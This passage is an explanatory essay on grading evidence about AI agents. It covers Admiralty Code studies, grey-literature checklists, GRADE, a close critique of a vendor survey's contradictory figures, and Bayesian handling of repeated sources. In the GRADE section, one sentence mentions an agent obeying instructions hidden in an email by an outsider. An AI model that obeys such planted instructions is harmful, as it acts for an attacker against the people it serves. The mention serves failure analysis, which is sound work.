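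A reader who traced the claim to its origin would have to grade DBS itself, and a B would be fair. The bank knows its own systems, and in the same interview Tan volunteered that a wealth-management advice tool it had tried with IBM Watson reached only about 80% accuracy and did not work out. But DBS also benefits from looking advanced. Other statements in its announcement need their own numbers. According to finews.asia, the bank wants to cut the time that relationship managers spend on credit memos and related work by at least 30%. That is a target, and anyone who wrote that DBS *had* saved 30% would be making a new claim, which should be graded 6 until the bank publishes a measurement.

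### How officers assign the codes

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied how officers rated reports in a US Army field exercise. According to Samet's summary, many of the reports had no ratings. Of the rated reports, 87% had a letter and number at the same level (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6). B2 accounted for 74% and A1 for 6%.

When three-quarters of all reports get the same rating, the rating does little to help an analyst decide which to read first. Reliable sources send true reports more often than unreliable ones, so even a careful officer would produce many matching pairs. Samet points out that when an officer knows nothing about a report except who sent it, the source's record is the best available estimate of whether the report is true. The 87% could therefore come from officers who checked each report, or from officers who rated the source and copied the level across. Miron, Patten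 and Halpin (1978) give some support to the second explanation, since they found that raters may use the letter as a cue for the number, but not the reverse.

Baker and Mace then compared the ratings of officers on an intelligence course with the answers their school considered correct. The officers differed from the school on the letter roughly one time in seven, and on the number about half the time. They did no better with a flow chart that broke the rating into simple steps. This is a problem for the code because readers tend to rely on the number at least as much as on the letter.

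Someone who grades fifty claims about AI agents in an afternoon may well give nearly all of them a C3. To keep the two ratings separate, she could rate the sources from a list without the statements while a colleague rates the statements with the source names removed. Baker and Mace did not test this method, but it at least makes it impossible to copy one rating from the other.

### How readers interpret the codes

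Samet studied how officers interpret the ratings. He gave written tasks to 37 US Army captains who were close to finishing a career course for intelligence officers, and repeated the main tasks two weeks later. Twenty-one of the captains had used the ratings in earlier work, for a median of 1.1 years. Another 12 officers attended both sessions, but he excluded them because some of their answers were incoherent.

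In one task, the captains imagined that the enemy would attack either camp X or camp Y. One report, marked A3, named X as the target, and another, marked C1, named Y. For 100 such pairs, the captains chose the target they thought more likely. One report in each pair had the better letter and the other had the better number. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one captain favoured the better letter in most of his choices in both sessions.

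In another task, the captains estimated the probability that a report was true for each of the 25 combinations of a letter from A to E and a number from 1 to 5. These are the average estimates for nine of them.

| | A (completely reliable) | C (fairly reliable) | E (unreliable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (confirmed by other sources) | 96% | 87% | 75% |
| 3 (possibly true) | 74% | 60% | 40% |
| 5 (improbable) | 38% | 25% | 14% |

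On average, one step down the number scale lowered the probability the captains assigned by about 15 points, and one step down the letter scale by about 7. They gave confirmed information from an unreliable source twice the probability of improbable information from a completely reliable one. That is reasonable if the ratings are sound, because a 1 means that someone else has checked the information.

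These averages hide large differences between people. When Samet showed the ratings one at a time, some captains took "fairly reliable" to mean a 40% chance that a report was true and others took it to mean 80%. The answers for "possibly true" covered the same range. So a reader may take a C to mean 40% when the person who assigned it meant 80%. Even "completely reliable" averaged only 86%. Meeland and Rhyne (1967) had earlier measured relative confidence and found that people trusted an A source as much as C, D and E sources put together, but they did not ask what probability each letter meant.

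The captains agreed much better on the order of the 25 combinations. Samet ranked the combinations by each captain's probabilities and compared the rankings for every pair of captains. The average correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A company could therefore use the codes to decide which claims about agents deserve more trust, but it would need to ask the grader what she meant by a C before it could safely use that grade in a calculation.

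Each captain was fairly consistent over the two weeks, but in about a third of cases, his choice between two camps in one task did not match the probabilities he gave the two codes in another. He had either given both codes the same probability or given the rejected report the higher one.

Samet also tested whether the captains believed in the rule of independence. He told them that a computer fault had removed one rating from a report, and asked how likely each possible value of the missing rating was. Ten captains treated the ratings as unrelated and gave each of the six levels an equal chance. The other 27 expected the ratings to match, so they took a B source to suggest a 2. When Samet asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgements independently.

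Nearly fifty years later, Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) ran two small experiments, asking a total of 57 people, most or all of them intelligence analysts, how likely information with a given code was to be accurate. Unlike Samet's captains, these analysts gave the letter and the number about the same weight. The researchers also asked about some codes twice, to see whether people would repeat their answers. People seemed more consistent when the two ratings matched, as in A1 or E5, than when they conflicted, as in A5 or E1. This seems natural, since a reader who sees A5 has to decide whether to believe the good source or the improbable content.

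Canadian defence researchers have since shown that this finding depended on how the 2023 team scored consistency. The team's score tended to give a lower error to pairs of answers near either end of the scale, partly because those answers have less room to differ. If a person's two answers average 95 out of 100, they can be at most ten points apart, because neither can go above 100, whereas answers that average 50 can be a hundred points apart. Codes like A1 and E5 attract answers near the ends, so people would look more consistent on them even if they had answered no more carefully.

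The researchers repeated the test with a new score and larger samples of 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each person saw six codes and used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered each question twice, except the one on trustworthiness. Both groups were most consistent on half-matched codes such as A3 and E3. The analysts were least consistent on fully matched codes, the opposite of the 2023 finding. When the researchers rescored the 2023 data, the average error was 0.20 for half-matched codes, 0.23 for conflicting ones and 0.30 for matched ones.

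This does not mean that matching ratings confuse people, because the new score is itself slightly biased and gives more weight to changes near the ends of the scale. The fairest comparison is between C3, A5 and E1, since all three attract answers near the middle. In the 2023 data the errors were 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, and only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. This small sample weakly supports the original idea, and the researchers call the evidence inconclusive. Graders of claims about AI therefore have no good reason to avoid a code like A5, or to move it towards A3, because they fear readers will handle it erratically.

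The larger samples also largely supported the 2023 finding on weight. The 74 analysts thought E1 information somewhat more likely to be accurate than A5, but they showed no preference when the two ratings conflicted less (A3 against C1, or C5 against E3). The members of the public showed no preference at all. Samet's captains may have relied more on the number because they were judging a concrete event, an attack on a camp, while the later groups saw only codes. The change in wording could also have played a part, because "confirmed by other sources" gives readers a reason to overlook a source's poor rating that "completely credible" does not.

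The wording of the question also matters. When the researchers asked how trustworthy the information was, people gave more weight to the source. So a manager who asks her staff whether a survey figure on AI agents is "trustworthy" will probably hear about the publisher's reputation. She will learn more about the figure if she asks how likely it is to be correct.

Readers often learn about a source only after they have taken in what it reported. Two other experiments tested how well intelligence analysts use new information about the reliability of their sources. One used a few pieces of intelligence and two levels of reliability, and the other used more sources and a five-point scale. The analysts were less likely to change their judgement much when they had more to analyse, though the amount of material may not be the whole explanation because the scale changed too. Someone who has read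 thirty figures on AI adoption and then learns that one may count chatbots as agents is in a similar position and will probably adjust too little, so it helps to settle the source's letter grade before reading the claim.

### One probability instead of two ratings

Samet concluded that the army should replace the two-part code with a single number for each report, the probability that it is true. The rater would base it on everything they know, including the source's record, other reports and the situation. He argued that the captains already relied mostly on the code's number, which rates the information, and that the two ratings overlapped so much that they were often not really separate. A percentage would also be less ambiguous than "possibly true". It could make finer distinctions, because neighbouring levels of the old scales were about 17 points apart on average. In 1970, NATO analysts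 had argued that numbers would be understood across languages and suit automated systems.

The Canadian experiments lend some support to this. Whatever the code, people's ratings of the information's accuracy predicted how likely they would be to use it. None of their other ratings did so consistently across both groups. If readers mostly want to know whether something is true, a grader may as well tell them directly.

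To assign a probability, the grader also has to state exactly what she is grading. For DBS, she might write 95% for "DBS uses AI agents to draft credit memos for corporate clients" and 50% for "the system consists of 70 to 80 separate agents". A B3 attached to a web page about the bank could refer to either. Unlike the codes in the table above, the two probabilities also show that the interesting part of the claim, the bank's use of agents, is nearly certain, while the more memorable number of agents is not.

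But a probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims a grader puts at 70% prove correct. Samet expected "formidable problems" with calibration and suggested training with feedback. Feedback is scarce for claims about AI agents, since nobody is likely to publish an audited count of DBS's agents. A grader can write 50% for years without finding out whether she should have written 20%. Of the 37 captains, 21 favoured a single scale and 16 opposed it. Only 11 wanted that scale to use numbers alone.

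Defenders of a two-part code can argue that a single probability leaves out useful information. In Samet's data, improbable information from a completely reliable source had an average probability of 38%, and possibly true information from an unreliable source averaged 40%. These probabilities are nearly the same, but an analyst should respond to the two reports very differently. A surprising report from a source that is almost always right is worth following up, while an ordinary statement from a habitual liar can usually wait. For example, if the Census Bureau reported that the share of firms using AI had halved in a month, a careful reader would check whether the questionnaire had changed before dismissing the figure, but would not investigate the same claim from an unknown website.

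A single probability can also lead readers to count evidence twice. Suppose a grader puts a claim at 80% partly because two newspapers carry it. A reader who has seen the same two newspapers treats them as further support and moves to 90%. If the grader had rated the source and the other evidence separately, the reader could have seen that the newspapers were already included.

Icard (2023, 2024) keeps two ratings but changes what they mean. He classes the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false, and describes each of the nine combinations in words. This would suit many claims about AI agents because it distinguishes a company that uses "agent" loosely from one that invents its figures, whereas both might get a D under the Admiralty Code. The Canadian researchers recommend comparing methods like this with the Admiralty Code to see which one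 people apply more reliably.

Samet still wanted to keep the ratings of sources. He thought that an intelligence service should keep an updated record of how often each source had been right, because the record helps to decide which sources to go on using. It also gives a starting estimate for a report when there is nothing else to judge it by. He suggested rating a source separately on each subject it covers. A company could do the same with its vendors and consultancies by keeping one list of sources that it updates over the years and assigning a probability to each claim that matters to a decision.

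On such a list, DBS might have a B for statements about which tools it has introduced and an F for statements about savings from its credit-memo system, since it has so far announced only a target. Once the bank reports how much time its relationship managers saved and explains how it measured this, the F can be replaced with a grade that rates its reliability.

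## Checklists and evidence grades for grey literature

The Admiralty Code suits informants because an officer can look up how often they have been right before. Many companies that publish figures on AI agents have no such record. But their reports have methods pages, dates and charts, and researchers in several fields have made tools for judging a document by these features.

### Six headings for one report

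The *AACODS Checklist* (Tyndall, 2010) groups questions about a document under authority, accuracy, coverage, objectivity, date and significance. The reader answers yes, no or "?", and there is no total score. Tyndall classes grey literature as expert opinion but wants readers to judge studies with their own data by the same tests as published ones.

Sinequa's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* is a useful test because it looks careful and is sceptical about agents. Sinequa sells software for searching company documents with AI, and its owner, ChapsVision, sells agents. Sinequa surveyed 740 senior people at large companies in March 2026 and reports that 51% have agents in live production but only 24% have "true" agents, which choose their own steps and tools.

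| Heading | What Tyndall asks | Answer for Sinequa's report |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who is responsible? Are they experts whom others cite? Is there a reference list? | Sinequa names no author and lists no references. Its owner builds agents, so it knows the subject. |
| Accuracy | Is there an aim and a method, and did the researchers keep to them? Did anyone review the work? Is the data collection explicit? | The aim is clear. The short methods section omits the response rate, the questionnaire and how Sinequa found its respondents. There is no sign of outside review. |
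| Coverage | Are the limits clear? | Yes. The sample covers companies in North America and Europe with at least 5,000 employees and $1 billion in revenue. |
| Objectivity | Is the standpoint clear? Does the work seem balanced? | The last page discloses what ChapsVision sells. The tone is balanced. |
| Date | Is there a date? Does the bibliography include recent work? | The survey has a date. There is no bibliography to check. |
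| Significance | Does the work add anything, or strengthen or refute a position? | Yes. Sinequa separates six kinds of system, from chatbots to teams of agents. |

The accuracy questions take the most work. Checking whether the researchers kept to their method means comparing one page with another, so the presence of a methods section isn't enough to answer yes. The subtitle of Sinequa's report refers to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue, but the sample starts at $1 billion. The share of respondents in live production is 51% in the text and 76% in a chart on the same page.

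The second contradiction seems to arise because Sinequa swapped two totals. The chart appears to show 7% of respondents investigating agents, 17% piloting, 25% in initial production, 36% scaling and 15% mature. Scaling and mature add up to 51%, and adding initial production makes 76%. Sinequa instead gives 51% as the share in production and 76% as the share "scaling" or "mature".

Sinequa's 24% figure seems to leave out every company in initial production, although Sinequa writes that it removed only those still investigating or piloting. The company reports that 46% of its scaling and mature companies run true agents. If those companies make up 51% of the sample, that is about 24% of all respondents, which matches the published figure. If they made up 76%, it would be 35%, which is impossible because only 29% of all respondents reported true agents at any stage. Based on respondents' own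 reports, the share with true agents in production is between 24% and 29%.

Some of the other figures are wrong. In the text, 43% of respondents name unreliable output as a barrier, 42% security and 40% accuracy, but the chart of the same barriers has 78%, 66% and 51%. The chart's first nine values match, in the same order, those in an earlier chart of the departments that use agents, so somebody probably copied that chart and forgot to change the numbers.

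Sinequa's claim that only 13% of leaders can easily tell an agent from a chatbot comes from a question about whether agent washing had damaged their trust in AI. The 13% chose the answer "No impact – can easily tell the difference". An executive who can easily tell the difference but now spends longer checking vendors would have chosen "minor skepticism", and Sinequa would have counted her among those who can't.

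On coverage, Sinequa warns that it did not test subgroup differences for statistical significance. It still calls the gap in teams of agents (12% of American organisations against 8% of European ones) the "sharpest divergence" between the regions. With roughly 470 respondents in North America and 270 in Europe, the margin of error on that difference is slightly more than four points, so the gap could be due to chance.

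The objectivity questions are the easiest for a biased source to pass. Sinequa asks whether agents are hype and answers "yes and no", which seems balanced. But it also tells companies that investing in agents without investing in the systems that connect them to company knowledge is "funding the wrong half of the stack". Sinequa sells such systems, and its report ends with a link to the product page.

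A reader could still fairly quote the report as evidence that about a quarter of large companies say they run true agents, and that many more use the word "agent" for assistants. The 13% figure and the chart of barriers are better left out.

### Adding up a score

*Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews* (Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä, 2017) is for software engineers who want to review blogs and white papers alongside journal articles. It starts with seven yes-or-no questions on whether to include grey literature, such as whether the formal literature lacks evidence and whether practitioners write a lot about the topic. A yes to any one of them suggests including it, and for AI agents the answer to both of these is yes. In one of the reviews the paper lists, on DevOps, a way of organising software teams, 201 of the 234 sources were grey.

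Their quality checklist resembles Tyndall's but gives a score, with up to one point for each of 20 criteria. As an example, they gave five documents on software testing scores of 13, 19, 16, 15.5 and 12. They suggest 10 as a possible threshold, which would admit all five.

Scored this way, Sinequa's report gets about 14. It loses points for its missing author and references, its failure to discuss related work, its commercial interest, conclusions that its data don't support and, on a strict view, its lack of impact. It earns points for a clear aim, a stated method, a date and a specific question. Garousi and colleagues put white papers in their most credible class, with books and government reports, so the report also gets a full point for being a white paper, which cancels the point it loses for commercial interest.

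A report with a perfect layout and an invented headline figure could still score 15, so a total like this can hide the most serious flaw. Garousi and colleagues warn that no single checklist fits every kind of grey literature and advise adapting theirs. For vendor surveys, it would make sense to require that the data support the conclusions, whatever the total score.

### GRADE and the effects of agents

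Because doctors rarely decide on a treatment from one document, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) rates all the evidence on one outcome together as high, moderate, low or very low. According to *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*, more than 65 organisations had adopted GRADE by the time of that study.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from other studies starts at low. Raters then move it down for any of five reasons:

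- risk of bias, when flaws in the studies could push the result one way
- inconsistency, when studies disagree
- indirectness, when the people or treatments studied differ from those in question
- imprecision, when the margin of error is wide
- publication bias, when unwelcome results have probably stayed unpublished

Raters can raise the grade of non-randomised evidence if the effect is very large, if larger doses have larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows this only for rigorous studies, so a vendor's claim of a tenfold improvement would not qualify on size alone. It also treats a set of small, industry-funded studies as grounds to suspect publication bias, and most published case studies of agents would fit that description.

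GRADE works reasonably well for claims about what agents achieve. Sinequa writes that agents in IT and customer service are "delivering measurable value", but none of its charts measures value, and it doesn't compare companies with and without agents. Guyatt and colleagues almost always rate evidence without a comparison group very low. METR's randomised trial with experienced programmers would start at high. It would drop one level for its wide confidence interval and, if the question is about today's agents, another for indirectness, ending at low.

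Harms that only treated people can suffer are an exception. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, of whom 1.64 per 1,000 were hospitalized with bleeding within 30 days. Few people bleed like this without the procedure, so the study gave strong evidence without a comparison group. The same reasoning could apply to some agent failures. If an outsider hides instructions in an email and an agent obeys them, a company without agents could not have had that failure, so a complete log of the agent's work would be good evidence of how often it happens.

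### Why GRADE fits adoption figures badly

GRADE was designed to compare treatments. To estimate what share of companies use agents, researchers need to choose companies at random, not assign agents at random. Under the usual rule, though, even a perfect census would start with a grade of "low" because it is not a randomised trial.

The closest official guidance is about prognosis, meaning how often something happens to a broad group of patients. *Use of GRADE for assessment of evidence about prognosis* (Iorio, Spencer and colleagues, 2015) starts observational evidence on such questions at a high rating. Medical researchers who count cases of a disease have not settled on this starting point. The review plan *Civic and community engagement among health profession students and professionals* follows Iorio and colleagues and starts at a high rating. Another review plan, *Prevalence of sexually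 transmitted infections among pregnant migrant and refugee women*, also cites guidance on prognosis but starts at a low one, and it states that no formal GRADE guidance exists for reviews of how common something is.

The choice of starting level makes little difference to Sinequa's 24%. A strict rater could take off two levels for bias, given the unexplained recruitment and contradictory figures, and another because surveys of agents disagree so widely, which gives a rating of very low from either start. The sample of 740 has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the figure avoids a penalty for imprecision. The starting level matters much more for the Census Bureau's figure on AI use. If a rater takes off one level because only about one in ten businesses replied, the figure ends at moderate from a high start and very low from a low start.

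The reasons for rating evidence down are more useful here than the grades. *Prevalence of Comorbidities in Inflammatory Bowel Disease* contains a version of them for counting patients that also works for counting companies. In that version, bias covers how researchers drew the sample and whether they checked their definitions, and indirectness covers how far the sample differs from the population in question. Sinequa's sample is a direct match for large Western companies but a poor match for all businesses.

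### Do raters agree, and are the grades right?

Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, asked ten students of health research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group to rate the evidence on 16 outcomes. After two training exercises, everyone rated the evidence by general impression, then again with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the students' agreement rose from 0.31 to 0.66 and the members' from 0.27 to 0.72. With four raters instead of two, the figures were 0.84 and 0.79. Letting pairs discuss their ratings and agree on one did not improve reliability.

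Raters with less preparation agreed less. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, had pairs of experienced reviewers apply GRADE to three medical reviews. All had read the guidance, but the team does not mention any joint training. Their agreement on the overall grade, corrected for chance, was 0.44 for one review and 0.18 for another. For the third, the team could calculate only raw agreement, which was 58%. The reviewers had the most trouble with precision, where agreement never rose above 0.21. In an early pilot, *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations*, 17 people with written instructions graded 12 sets of evidence, and agreement ranged from 0 to 0.82 depending on the question.

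Training probably explains part of the difference, but neither Mustafa's team nor Hartling's compared trained and untrained raters on the same evidence. Mustafa's raters had also already looked at each outcome once before they used GRADE, which may have helped them. The AACODS checklist has no published agreement figures, and Garousi and colleagues scored their five documents only to demonstrate the method.

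Agreement on grades is of little use if the grades are wrong. One test is whether results with high grades change less when new studies come out. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, ran this test on 160 sets of evidence. Experts expected at least 86% of the high-graded results to stay stable, but only 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of stable. They expected at most a third of the lowest-graded results to stay stable, but more than half did. The grades were little better than chance at separating stable results from unstable ones.

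Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues (2024), in *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, found more support for the top grade. They compared old and updated versions of 150 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Of the 29 reviews with high-certainty evidence, 27 kept the same direction of effect and statistical significance. So did 75.6% of reviews with moderate-certainty evidence, 64.6% with low and 75.0% with very low, which means very low evidence held up about as well as moderate.

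Nearly all evidence about AI agents would fall into those three lower grades, so a long argument over whether a vendor's survey is low or very low is probably a waste of time. A team would do better to separate the few strong results from the rest and write down what is wrong with each of the others. A figure graded very low may still be accurate.

### What grey literature does to medical reviews

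Leaving out grey literature may change a review's result. Medical researchers have tested this on meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies into one estimate. *Does the inclusion of grey literature influence estimates of intervention effectiveness*, by McAuley and colleagues (2000), reports that across 41 meta-analyses, published studies gave treatment effects 15% larger than grey ones (confidence interval 4% to 28%). *Grey literature in meta-analyses of randomized trials of health care interventions*, by Hopewell, McDonald and colleagues, also reports larger effects in published trials.

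Later work suggests that leaving out grey literature often matters little. Schmucker, Blümle and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review finds that study data not published in full text articles*, reviewed seven research projects covering 187 meta-analyses and more than 400,000 patients. In two projects, published studies showed significantly larger effects, by 15% and 34%, though the 15% is McAuley's result and so adds no new support. In the other five, adding grey or unpublished data did not significantly change the findings. Schmucker and colleagues advise reviewers to weigh the benefit of finding such data against the time and cost.

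Fields differ in how often their meta-analyses include unpublished studies. In *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) found that 31% of the meta-analyses they sampled did so. The share was about two-thirds in psychology and in business and economics.

These results do not carry over directly to AI agents. In Hopewell's review, 55% of the grey literature was conference abstracts and 30% was unpublished data, which often come from researchers who never wrote a full article or had nothing exciting to report. White papers on agents are closer to advertisements, and companies have a strong incentive to publish exciting results. The missing evidence is from pilots that companies quietly ended, so adding more white papers to a review could make its estimate worse. Reviewers would learn more from documents that were not written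 to sell anything, such as audit reports and court filings.

### When AI writes the report

In 2010 a long reference list was some evidence that a person had spent time on a report. A report does better on three of Tyndall's questions if it has a bibliography, and on others if it states its method and limits. A language model can now write all of these in a minute, even for a survey that never took place. Wu and colleagues warn that AI could generate fake studies in large numbers, which may change the case for including unpublished work.

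In the opinion paper *Challenges in Evaluating the Quality and Credibility of AI-Generated Grey Literature*, Savić (2025) argues that models produce text faster than reviewers can check it and sometimes invent facts. The paper does not estimate how much grey literature AI writes. Savić proposes labels for AI-generated text and software to detect it. But a dishonest publisher won't use the label, and a detector would also flag a sound survey whose writers used AI to tidy their prose. Knowing whether AI wrote a text also doesn't establish whether it is accurate, since both people and models can make errors like Sinequa's duplicated chart.

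Checks that go outside the document still work. Savić describes two methods used to teach people to judge websites. RADAR has five criteria, including appearance, which is now very weak evidence of reliability. SIFT tells readers to stop, investigate the source, find better coverage and trace claims to their original context. Tyndall similarly tells readers of second-hand material to go back to the original.

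Opening the cited sources catches invented references and real ones that don't support the claim. Savić cites a 2018 paper by Vincent and Hecht as a call for new ways to evaluate AI-generated content. Its title in his reference list is about "data strikes", a form of social protest against data-driven technologies. The paper may still make the argument he cites it for, but a reader should open it before repeating the claim.

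For a survey, the reader can ask the publisher for the questionnaire, the number of people invited and the raw counts. Garousi and colleagues describe reviewers who emailed and even phoned people for such details, because the documents contained only part of the data and the rest was in "peoples' heads". They also recommend copying the exact passage behind each figure into the reviewer's notes so that a colleague can check it.

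The most useful thing to request from Sinequa would be a table of the five stages of adoption against the six kinds of system. Its thirty counts would add up to 740 and show how many companies in initial production run true agents. Someone could invent the counts, but would have to make them fit the published percentages. A reader could also ask which company recruited the respondents, and then ask that company whether the survey took place.

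## Turning a grade into a weight

A manager who has graded a claim still has to decide how far it should change her mind. Suppose a company announces that its AI agents resolve most customer cases unaided, and she is thinking of buying similar agents. If she has graded the claim C3, she knows to be careful, but not whether to become slightly or much more confident. She can use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to work out how much her confidence should change.

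### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express what the manager believed before the announcement, and the posterior odds express what she should believe after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the company would make this announcement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would do so if the claim were false. To turn odds back into a probability, she divides the odds by one plus the odds.

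She starts at 30%, or odds of 0.43. If the agents do resolve most cases, she thinks the company would announce it with probability 0.9. If they don't, she puts the probability at 0.6, because a company can get to "most" by counting generously. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the posterior odds are 0.43 × 1.5, or 0.64, which is a probability of 39%.

Counting companies gives the same answer. Suppose that of 100 companies like this one, 30 have agents that resolve most cases. Of those 30, 27 announce it, and 42 of the other 70 make the same claim. That makes 69 announcements, of which 27, or 39%, are true. Silence is also evidence, because only three of the 31 silent companies, or 10%, have agents that good.

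A source's weight depends on how often it would make the same claim if the claim were false. If a company would make an announcement whatever its agents did, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind, even if the claim is true.

A sensible prior comes from how common the claimed result is among similar organisations, but in customer service that can be hard to find. Agile Brand Guide's *Companies are deploying AI in customer experience faster than they can make* (2026) reprints a press release from Talkdesk, which sells customer-service software. According to Talkdesk, 98% of organisations have deployed AI somewhere in their dealings with customers, but only 15% combine agents with coordination across departments to resolve customers' needs from start to finish. The 98% would be a poor prior, since having some AI is very different from resolving most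 cases with it. The 15% is closer, though it describes how companies have set up their systems rather than how many cases the agents close, and Talkdesk gains if companies think they are behind. If the manager started from 15%, the announcement would raise her estimate only to 21%, so her choice of prior matters more here than the announcement.

### From an Admiralty code to a ratio

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, turned Admiralty codes into weights. They asked 227 Canadians with university degrees to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using a background check and two informants with codes such as A1 and F3. Before seeing any case, the participants stated how likely it was that a claim with each code would be accurate. Karvetski and Mandel took a rating of 95% for A1 to mean that the participant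 expected an A1 informant to name the right group 95% of the time and the wrong one 5% of the time, a ratio of 19 to 1.

In the worked example, the background check makes it 75% likely that the suspect is a street artist, which is odds of 3. An F3 informant, whom the participant considers 55% likely to be right, agrees, but an A1 informant, considered 95% likely to be right, says he is a gang member. The odds become 3 × 1.22 ÷ 19, or 0.19, so the probability that he is a street artist falls to 16%. The participants' own final judgements were too cautious, moving less than the probabilities they had given for the codes required.

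Karvetski and Mandel also cite a survey in which 82 intelligence experts put A1 at 93%, C3 at 61% and F3 at 53% on average. The same conversion gives ratios of about 13, 1.6 and 1.1, so a C3 report would weigh about as much as the company's announcement and an F3 report would add almost nothing.

This conversion can mislead when the source is a company. It assumes that the informant is equally ready to report either outcome, but a company that would gladly announce success will rarely announce that its agents resolve few cases. The number in the code is also a problem because it already reflects what the grader knows, so combining it with a prior built on the same knowledge counts that knowledge twice. The probabilities that Samet's captains gave to each code have the same problem, since they describe how likely a report is to be true, not how much it should change the view of someone who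 already has an opinion. It is safer to put everything known beforehand into the prior and base the ratio on the source's record, access and motives.

### When several sources agree

Suppose the manager misses the announcement but reads three news stories about it. If she treats each story as separate evidence, she multiplies by 1.5 three times and gets 59%. If she then finds the announcement and counts it too, she gets 68%. The right answer is still 39%. The journalists would have written their stories about the announcement whether or not the announcement was true, so the stories have a ratio of 1. Circular reporting like this is why none of the reports on DBS's agents got a 1 for credibility.

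An independent audit would raise the manager's confidence much more. Suppose an auditor would confirm the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false, a ratio of 8. If the audit confirms the claim, the manager's probability rises from 39%, based on the single announcement, to 84%. The ratio of 8 holds only if the auditor reads the case records herself. If she just checks the company's sums, she relies on its definition of a resolved case, and her report adds little.

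According to Bovens and Hartmann, in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, belief in several independent reports should depend on how reliable the sources are, how well the reports fit what people already believe, and how well they fit one another. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, explains that several philosophers have proved that under certain conditions agreement cannot make a claim more probable. The odds form shows one such case. If each source has a likelihood ratio of 1, the product is 1 however many sources there are. Ten newsletters that print every press release therefore add nothing by agreeing, even if they are independent of one another.

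A second report can still add evidence when it shares a source with the first. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of two friends who both predict a storm. Someone who thinks a storm is 50% likely should raise that to 68% after hearing the first friend. After hearing the second, she should raise it to 82% if the friends used different weather forecasts, or 76% if they used the same one. The second friend still helps when the forecast is shared because either friend might have misremembered it, and their agreement makes that less likely. Further news stories about a press release add little in this way, because anyone can read the release and check that the journalist copied it correctly.

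Repetition by one source can even add to the evidence. Pilditch and colleagues point out that consistent results from the same measuring instrument are some evidence that the instrument works. A company that publishes its resolution rate every quarter, using the same method, similarly gives readers some reason to think its numbers aren't random. But a method that always overcounts resolutions would be just as consistent.

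People are poor at discounting repetition. In *Any consensus will do*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2018) showed 240 people invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic one. The other two groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. For one of these groups, the optimistic articles cited four different experts, and for the other they all cited the same expert. Four experts raised confidence in the optimistic view by 15 points out of 100, and one expert cited four times raised it by 13, a difference that could be due to chance. Readers may have assumed that journalists check what they print, so the researchers repeated the test with student essays about a tax proposal. Confidence rose by about eight points whether the agreement came from different sources or the same one.

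The effect seems to have a limit. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed people up to ten mock social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops. After four posts, confidence had risen by similar amounts whether the posts cited one expert or several. Over the next six, it kept rising for people who saw new experts and stayed flat for those who saw the same one. A manager who meets a claim about agents three or four times is in the range where repetition raises confidence most. Readers who saw the same expert also kept the confidence they had already gained, even after it stopped rising.

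Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested people on numerical estimates that shared some of their information. They scored each person on a scale where 0 means allowing for the overlap correctly and 1 means ignoring it. The median was 0.68, and it was still 0.65 in a version with higher stakes, where average earnings nearly doubled. When they made the task simpler, the median fell to zero. This suggests that people can handle overlap when it is easy to see, so a grader would probably do better with a column for the origin of each report than with a reminder to be careful.

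### Counting the effective number of sources

Most groups of reports fall somewhere between copies and fully independent evidence. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. A formula from survey sampling gives that smaller number:

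effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of reports and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent reports to 1 for copies. The correlation has to be between errors because good sources often agree simply by being right.

| Reports | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1 |
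| 100 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1 |

As correlated trials are added, the effective number of independent trials levels off at 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between trials. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) notes that with a correlation of only 0.1, 100 trials and 1,000 trials each provide about as much evidence as ten independent trials.

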